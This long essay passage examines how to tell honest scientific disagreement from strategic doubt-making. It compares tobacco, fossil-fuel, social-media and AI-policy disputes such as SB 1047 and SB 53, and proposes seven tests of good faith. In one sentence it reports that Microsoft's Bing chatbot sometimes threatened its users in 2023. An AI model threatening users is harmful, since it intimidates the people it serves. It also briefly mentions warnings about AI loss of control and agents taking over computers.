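The entry on substitutes depends on what a safeguard would require. Anthropic has nothing to sell in place of a frontier model, so a law that stopped development would meet the kind of resistance oil companies gave to carbon limits. In *Smokescreen*, Laura Hiscott (2025) distinguishes limits on development from process rules, such as requirements to register models and document their risks. She compares process rules to nutrition labels and limits to bans on ingredients. Seat belts, like process rules, didn't change how people used the product, and they came fairly quickly.

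The most worrying similarity between AI and leaded petrol is industry's control of the evidence about risks. Hiscott writes that AI companies do a large share of safety research and have become more secretive about the results. A 2024 index that Bommasani and colleagues cite gave the main developers an average of 31 per cent for openness about how they reduce risks, and 15 per cent for openness about their models' effects on the world. Some companies have since let in outside evaluators, but only voluntarily. Public money has rarely filled such gaps. Over two decades, only about 3 per cent of the European Union's €28.5 billion for research on nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology went to studying hazards.

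Unlike leaded petrol in 1925, AI already has a large body of independent scientists studying its dangers. Bommasani and colleagues rely on an international report by 96 experts, led by Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel that 30 countries helped nominate. The experts, who had no power to require action, found clear evidence of some harms, such as scams and biased decisions. They also found growing evidence of risks from AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. Some experts expected such harm within months, while others thought it was decades away.

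By this report's measure, the delay for AI is already short. The heads of the leading companies warned of extinction from AI in May 2023, the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California signed SB 53 a little over two years after the warning. But SB 53 mostly requires companies to describe what they are doing, and in that respect it resembles the cigarette label of 1965. If Congress made SB 53's reporting duties national law and barred states from going further, it would repeat the bargain behind that label.

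## How to tell honest disagreement from strategy

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote three passages by people who opposed acting on a warning. They hide the words that reveal the subject and ask readers to guess who was talking about AI and who about tobacco or fossil fuels. One speaker wanted no action "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". The second granted that the risks might justify a precaution but said that "current evidence suggests otherwise". The third thought the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

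The first passage comes from a cancer doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965. The second comes from a 2024 letter by Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California, who opposed the state's AI safety bill, SB 1047. The third is by Fred Singer, who was arguing against action on climate change in 1990.

Casper and colleagues chose the passages because they sound alike. Almost anyone who doubts a warning will say that the evidence is too weak. A doctor who said so in 1992 about breast implants and immune disease would have been largely right. *Legitimate disagreement* is dispute by people who would change their view if the evidence changed. A single passage rarely shows whether the speaker would do that.

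### A list of tactics with nothing to compare it to

Goldberg and Vandenberg's catalogue of 28 tactics is not enough to tell honest disagreement from strategy, because it covers only five groups, all of them already notorious. All five attacked the design of unwelcome studies, but honest scientists criticise study design too, and the catalogue cannot show how often they do.

In *The Corporate Playbook* (2025), Christopher Snowdon of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank, turns this into a general objection. He looked at a review listing 35 papers on the political tactics of companies that sell unhealthy products, none of which included a harmless industry for comparison. He then made his own comparison, using accounts of the campaign for England's 2007 smoking ban written by staff of Action on Smoking and Health, a pressure group. The campaigners had lobbied,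 commissioned research, built a coalition, set out to divide their opponents, and warned pub owners that their employees might sue. By his count, they used every tactic except financial inducements on a widely used list of six tobacco industry tactics.

Snowdon rightly calls it a fallacy to argue that because cigarette makers denied a real harm, any industry that denies a harm must be hiding one. He also observes that companies use the same tactics when they win as when they lose, so the tactics cannot explain the result. The older disputes support this, since industries attacked their critics and predicted ruin both in cases that ended quickly and in those that dragged on.

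His objection is weaker against tactics that few honest people use, such as hiding results, and Snowdon largely agrees. He writes that the tobacco story was scandalous because executives suppressed unfavourable evidence and hid what they knew, and that there is little or no evidence of the food, alcohol and gambling industries doing the same. That may be so, but few companies in those industries have had to disclose their internal documents.

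Tobacco companies have given money to Snowdon's institute in the past, which the paper's notes on the institute and its author do not mention. Readers ought to know about the funding, but it is a poor reason to dismiss his point about comparison groups, which anyone can check by reading the studies.

### When a sign counts as evidence

A sign of bad faith is useful only if strategists show it more often than honest critics do. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 organisations have publicly disputed a warning. Of these, 300 are strategists, who know their case is weaker than they claim, and 700 believe what they say. Someone who knows nothing else about an organisation should put the chance that it is a strategist at 30 per cent.

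| Sign | Strategists who show it | Honest critics who show it | Chance that an organisation showing it is a strategist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks the design of unwelcome studies | 285 of 300 (95%) | 560 of 700 (80%) | 285 of 845, or 34% |
| Has private papers that contradict its public claims | 120 of 300 (40%) | 14 of 700 (2%) | 120 of 134, or 90% |

In the catalogue, nearly every strategist attacks study design, but honest critics do so almost as often, so these attacks are only weak evidence of strategy. Contradictory papers are much stronger evidence. They appear for fewer than half of strategists, but they are 20 times as common among strategists as among honest critics.

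Goldberg and Vandenberg suggest that a variety of tactics is stronger evidence than one. In this example, five independent signs, each as weak as the first, would together raise the chance from 30 to about 50 per cent. But the signs are seldom independent. A company or charity that hires a public relations firm may get a conference, a friendly professor and a critique of the other side's studies in one package.

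If investigators have read the organisation's files and found no contradictory papers, the chance that it is a strategist falls from 30 to 21 per cent (180 of the remaining 866). If the files are closed, the chance stays at 30 per cent.

Researchers have seldom measured how honest critics behave. Hardie, McCool and Freeman (2022) came fairly close in *Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations*, which compared 21 submissions from tobacco and e-cigarette businesses with 36 from health organisations on New Zealand's 2020 vaping bill. About 63 per cent of the industry's citations were to work that was not peer-reviewed, against 36 per cent of the health organisations'. That ratio is less than two to one, so it is a weak sign of strategy. Sources with ties to the tobacco industry made up 15.5 per cent of the industry's citations and 4.3 per cent of the health organisations',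 a ratio of more than three to one. But the industry group may include honest critics, such as a vape shop owner who sincerely believes that vaping saves smokers' lives.

Hardie and colleagues also found industry bodies and health organisations citing the same three documents about vaping among young people. All three industry bodies that cited them argued that vaping was rare among teenagers or was replacing cigarettes. Four health organisations agreed, while 14 others warned that too many teenagers had taken it up. Much of the difference came from whether a group worried more about adults trying to quit smoking or about teenagers who had never smoked. More data would not have settled which concern should come first, and groups could disagree about that without either side being dishonest.

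### Can anyone identify bad faith?

The philosophers de Melo-Martín and Intemann are more pessimistic than Snowdon. In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), they argue that the usual ways of identifying harmful scientific dissent are flawed because each misses some harmful dissent or excludes some that is useful.

A journal that excluded everyone with a financial stake would exclude Paul Offit, a prominent defender of vaccine safety who has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the United Nations' climate panel and had investments in alternative energy. Both examples come from Intemann and de Melo-Martín's book *The Fight against Doubt*, and Furman repeats them in a review with the same title. Excluding people who act in bad faith is also hard, because scientists do research for many reasons and outsiders can only guess at them. An earlier article by Intemann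 and de Melo-Martín, *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?* (2014), rejected two other criteria, whether dissenters respond to criticism and whether they share some standards with the scientists they criticise.

The two philosophers' second objection is that even if people could reliably identify harmful dissent, they would still have to ban it, rebut it or discredit the dissenters, and none of these looks promising. The philosophers would instead put the effort into making scientific institutions more trustworthy.

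Miller, in *When is Scientific Dissent Epistemically Inappropriate?* (2021), answers the first objection by judging conduct instead of motive. He calls dissent inappropriate if it meets any one of three conditions:

1. It came from a politically illegitimate process, for example one that massive lobbying had distorted.
2. It would unfairly place the risk of error on other people.
3. It relies on a standard of evidence that no meaningful finding could meet, or one that its users know is likely to rule out some result in advance.

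Miller illustrates the third with a company's test of corn that carried a gene for an insect poison. After eight days, almost all the ladybirds that had eaten the corn were dead. In a later experiment, the researcher stopped recording on the seventh day and judged the corn safe for ladybirds, a result readers can reject without knowing the researcher's motives.

The other two conditions are harder to use. People who disagree about a policy will usually disagree about whether its risks are fair. Miller considers scientists who deny that HIV causes AIDS and blame the drugs for patients' illness. In their view, treating patients is the unfair risk. Miller would go by the side whose view more probably rests on knowledge, but that means settling much of the scientific question first, which is what the test was supposed to help with.

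In *Navigating Dissent by Managing Value Judgments*, Elliott accepts that criteria like Miller's identify flagrant cases but leave many others unclear. One unclear case is bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, where some commentators see industry influence behind the doubts and others think the doubts deserve consideration. He proposes identifying the value judgements in such disputes and arguing about them openly, an approach that would have suited the New Zealand debate.

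The philosophers' objection is strongest when people use a test to decide who may speak. A reader who only wants to know how much weight to give a claim can still use an imperfect test, as a doctor uses a symptom that fits several diseases.

### Seven tests, and how each can fail

| Question to ask | Why an honest speaker might fail | Why a strategist might pass |
|---|---|---|
| Do private statements match public ones? | One employee's memo may not be the organisation's view | Staff avoid writing doubts down, or nobody can see the files |
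| Does the speaker ask for as much proof of benefits as of harms? | One mistake may cost far more than the other | A high standard for both still delays action |
| Has the speaker named in advance what would change their mind? | Research raises questions nobody foresaw | The evidence they name may be impossible to get |
| Can critics get the data? | Privacy law can forbid sharing it | They release only part of it |
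| Has the speaker disclosed their interests? | People forget old ties or think them irrelevant | Someone can disclose an interest and still mislead |
| Are the citations accurate? | Everyone makes mistakes | They quote accurately and leave out the rest |
| Would the speaker accept a limit that also bound rivals? | They may think the limit harmful whoever it binds | They know the rival will refuse |

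The cigarette and oil companies' files show how much the first test can reveal. We can also apply it without a leak when a company's old papers are already public. In 2012 four tobacco companies told the British government that plain packs would not reduce smoking. The industry's own research, which earlier lawsuits had made public, showed that a pack's style affected how smokers thought the cigarettes tasted and how attractive young people found them. None of the four companies cited this research, according to *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and colleagues, 2014).

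Research by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gives a clear example of the second test. Scientists usually ask how often chance alone would produce a result as large as theirs, and the usual limit is 5 per cent. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out that Meta published findings of *benefits* to well-being that used a looser limit of 10 per cent. Studies of possible *harm* to the 2020 election, which Meta ran with academics, used a stricter method that corrects for testing many outcomes at once. In one of them, people who left the platform cast 2.6 per cent fewer votes for Donald Trump. The figure for chance was 1.5 per cent before correction and 7.6 per cent after it, so the researchers did not count the result as significant, though it would have passed the limit used for well-being.

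The correction was good practice, since anyone who tests enough outcomes will find something by chance. Different teams wrote the papers and may have followed different habits, but a reader can still hold both to the same standard.

DuPont's 1975 promise to stop making CFCs shows the value of the third test, and also how vague wording can let a company avoid keeping its promise. In 2012, tobacco companies set a condition that nobody could meet. They dismissed studies of how people react to plain packs and wanted evidence of actual smoking, which could exist only after some country had adopted the packs. Australia was about to do so, but one submission warned that differences between markets might make the Australian results useless elsewhere. Ulucanlar and colleagues conclude that, on this reasoning, no country could ever act. Miller's third condition would also exclude the companies' demand.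 A fair version of the question requires a result that a real study could deliver within a few years.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe Social Science One, a scheme under which Facebook was to share data with academics. The academics waited almost two years for the data, and after they had published several papers, it emerged that nearly half the users whose politics Facebook had identified were missing. There is no sign that Facebook left them out on purpose. But outsiders had no other source to check the data against, so for a while the scheme formally passed the data-access test even though the data led to wrong results.

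Casper and colleagues also ask whether people who demand evidence support collecting it, which may be the most useful question for AI. They argue that holding out for strong evidence can make evidence harder to get, because companies have little reason to publish what embarrasses them. After users found in 2023 that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes threatened them, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it.

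Disclosing industry ties is the easiest test to pass, and Etzel and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient. They cite a journal issue on e-cigarettes in which every article came from scientists at JUUL, a leading maker, or from consultants to the tobacco industry. It appeared while the US Food and Drug Administration was deciding whether JUUL could go on selling its products. Some AI researchers have failed even this test. In 2024 seventeen of them published a call for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy, and Casper and colleagues found that five had not listed their ties to companies that regulation might affect, including a vice-presidency at Meta. The article later gained a note that several authors had other affiliations, but the note did not name them. Their advice might still be good, but legislators reading it should have been told about these ties.

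The seventh test applies to people who justify staying in a race by saying "we cannot stop because they won't." If they are sincere, they should welcome a rule that stops both sides. DuPont supported a treaty on CFCs that bound its European rivals. Exxon's chairman, by contrast, urged developing countries not to restrict fossil fuels in the same autumn that his allies ran advertisements attacking the Kyoto treaty for leaving those countries out.

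### Checking the quotations

Checking a company's citations against the original studies requires no leaked documents or guesses about motive. Ulucanlar and colleagues did this for two of the tobacco companies' submissions on plain packaging. They found 28 misleading uses of evidence in 15 pages from British American Tobacco and 13 in 26 pages from Japan Tobacco International.

Tobacco companies opposing plain packaging sometimes left out part of the evidence they cited. Japan Tobacco quoted a government-commissioned review of the research as finding that the "overall pattern of findings is mixed", but omitted the rest of the sentence, which said the findings tended to support the idea that plain packs deter smoking. British American Tobacco cited a survey in which no smoker gave packaging as a main reason for quitting, but the survey had not offered packaging as an answer.

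Another case is less clear. British American Tobacco quoted American regulators as saying that the estimated effect of picture warnings was "in general not statistically distinguishable from zero". The quotation was accurate, from page 230 of a 231-page document, and the weakness it described was real. But the company left out the estimate itself. In the same sentence, the regulators had written that both of their methods pointed to less smoking, and that the uncertainty came from having very little data.

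The companies also hired experts to examine individual studies. Ulucanlar and colleagues found that these experts reviewed 23 studies and judged all of them unreliable. The government's review had rated 21 of them medium in quality and two high. When a critic finds some studies good and others bad, that at least shows that the verdict depends on the study.

One experienced researcher took 26 working days to check 105 pages. The four companies had sent 1,521, so checking even half of them that closely would take about 190 working days. Officials could check a random sample of citations instead. If one citation in five is misleading, a random 20 will include at least one misleading one about 99 times in 100. In *'It will harm business and increase illicit trade'*, Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore (2014) examined 74 sources that the companies had cited on the economic arguments and found the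 quality poor.

Britain made plain packs compulsory in 2016. Ulucanlar and colleagues did not check health groups' submissions in the same way, so their count of misleading quotations shows that the companies' submissions were unreliable, but not how much worse they were than everyone else's.

### The same tests for people who warn

People who give warnings can fail all of these tests. Michael Siegel, a public health researcher who had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities, thought some anti-smoking groups were overstating how quickly second-hand smoke damages the heart. He writes in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects* that after he said so, fellow campaigners called him a traitor, accused him of taking tobacco money and removed him from their email list.

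Siegel still believed that second-hand smoke was harmful and wanted the bans, so he lost friends over his criticism and gained nothing obvious from it. That makes his criticism more credible, for the same reason as a company chemist's memo against cigarettes. His expulsion also weakened his opponents' position, because when a group punishes members who disagree, outsiders can no longer tell whether the rest agree or are keeping quiet. Elliott reports that some scholars call the result "manufactured consensus", the claim that scientists agree when reasonable scientists disagree. Some commentators think journalists made this mistake early in the Covid pandemic by treating the virus's origin as settled.

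The same questions apply to warnings about AI. In September 2026, Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over computers across the internet within 6 to 12 months, and he deserves credit for giving a date. If outside evaluators find in September 2027 that no agents are close to being able to do this, he should say he was wrong about the timing. No evidence can refute a warning with no date and no measurable sign of progress, just as no evidence could satisfy the tobacco companies' demand for proof.

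Casper and colleagues do reasonably well on citation, since they printed the answers to their quiz in a footnote and warned readers against judging people by quotations out of context. But the quiz consists of such quotations, and in the second passage they hid the words that would show which risks the members of Congress had in mind.

### Social media and teenagers

The dispute over whether social media harms teenagers shows that a company can behave badly while the science remains unsettled. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), told Congress that research showed using social apps to connect with other people could be good for mental health. That September the Wall Street Journal published internal research that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. According to one slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls.

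Meta replied that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies. It added that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The reply was fair but incomplete, and many people who repeated the figure left out the qualification. The girls were also giving their opinions about what had affected them, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. Zuckerberg's statement to Congress may have been true too. He reported the good news and left out the bad, which is selective but a smaller offence than R.J. Reynolds telling a schoolteacher that science had found no direct causal link between smoking and any disease.

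Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that four Meta staff members later gave Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children using its virtual reality headsets. The staff members say that company lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children. Meta says that any deletions protected minors' privacy. If the staff are right, the first test has a serious gap, because a company that avoids learning about a harm will have no private papers that contradict its public statements.

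Scientists outside the company disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the differences in their well-being. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge answered that such averages mix social media with television and games, and girls with boys, and that the link is stronger for girls who use social media heavily. An average can also hide serious harm to a few. Suppose social media lowers the well-being of one teenager in 20 by 20 points on a 100-point scale and does not affect the rest. The average would fall by only one point, which is hard to detect, even though 50 pupils in a school of 1,000 would be seriously harmed.

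Experiments have not settled the matter either. Most ask people to give up a platform for a few weeks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that a short break is unlikely to undo depression that built up over years, and that someone who quits alone still lives among people who use the platform. The objection is reasonable, but someone who rejects every trial that finds little harm should say what kind of study they would accept. One option is to compare places where a platform arrived at different times. Economists who did this for Facebook's spread across American colleges in the 2000s found that students' mental health got worse after it arrived. They studied college students and an early version of Facebook, so the effect on today's 13-year-olds remains uncertain.

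Meta could help answer the question, because it has data on what each teenager sees. It has agreed to give four research teams data on teenage users, through the non-profit Center for Open Science, but the teams are not allowed to ask which posts the teenagers saw. Meta's own researchers had studied this, and found that material close to eating disorder content made up 10.5 per cent of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3 per cent for other teenagers. The gap does not prove that the posts caused the problems, because teenagers who already have body image problems may look for such posts. Outside researchers could try to find out which came first if they had the data.

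In March 2026, while scientists still disagreed about how social media affects teenagers, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law in a case about children's safety on its apps. The same week, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit by a young woman who said their products had damaged her mental health as a child. Jurors in such cases decide how particular companies behaved and whether that harmed particular people, not how social media affects the average teenager. A researcher can therefore accept both verdicts and still think the average effect is small, and publishing a result that Meta likes doesn't make that researcher its advocate.

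### "Little scientific evidence", 2024

In the 2024 letter against SB 1047, Lofgren and her colleagues also wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced AI models causing mass casualties or creating weapons. Was this honest disagreement?

It was mostly accurate as a description of the research. Early that year, OpenAI and the think tank RAND had each published experiments on whether chatbots helped people plan a biological attack. RAND found no significant difference between teams with and without chatbots, and OpenAI found at most a slight advantage. OpenAI had an interest in that result because it sold chatbots, but RAND did not sell them.

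The inference from it was weaker, because the studies tested models from 2023 and the bill covered larger ones. A good record with earlier versions is only limited evidence about the next one. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. Finding no clear effect in a small study is also different from showing that there is none. British American Tobacco made a cruder version of that mistake with its survey of people who had quit smoking.

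The letter does worse on the second test. Its signers called the bill's concern with "hypothetical risks" misplaced, but then worried about the bill's unintended consequences, which were also hypothetical because the bill had never been in force. They could have argued that both sides were forecasting and that their own forecast was better supported.

Other people with very different stakes in AI made similar demands for evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that backs AI companies, wanted no new kind of regulation until people understood what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who had no comparable stake in the outcome, wrote that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from very advanced AI were not meaningful because no past data exist to check them. A demand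 for past cases rules out any precaution against the first catastrophe, whoever makes it. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a precise figure for the risk would be a guess, and a government can act without a precise figure.

What these sceptics did next is better evidence of whether they were arguing in good faith. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for rules that would mainly produce evidence. SB 1047 was a poor test of support for such rules, since someone could want its incident reports and still object to its liability provisions. SB 53, the milder law that followed, was a better test, because a critic whose only complaint was missing evidence had good reason to support its reporting duties.

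Some opponents of SB 53 may still prefer a single national law. Members of Congress can propose one, and companies that want it can say which reporting requirements they would accept.

New evidence of risk has also emerged since 2024, including the international experts' report on biological risks and the attack on Hugging Face. Neither proves a catastrophe is coming, but anyone who said in 2024 that their view depended on the evidence should now be somewhat more worried, or be able to explain why not.
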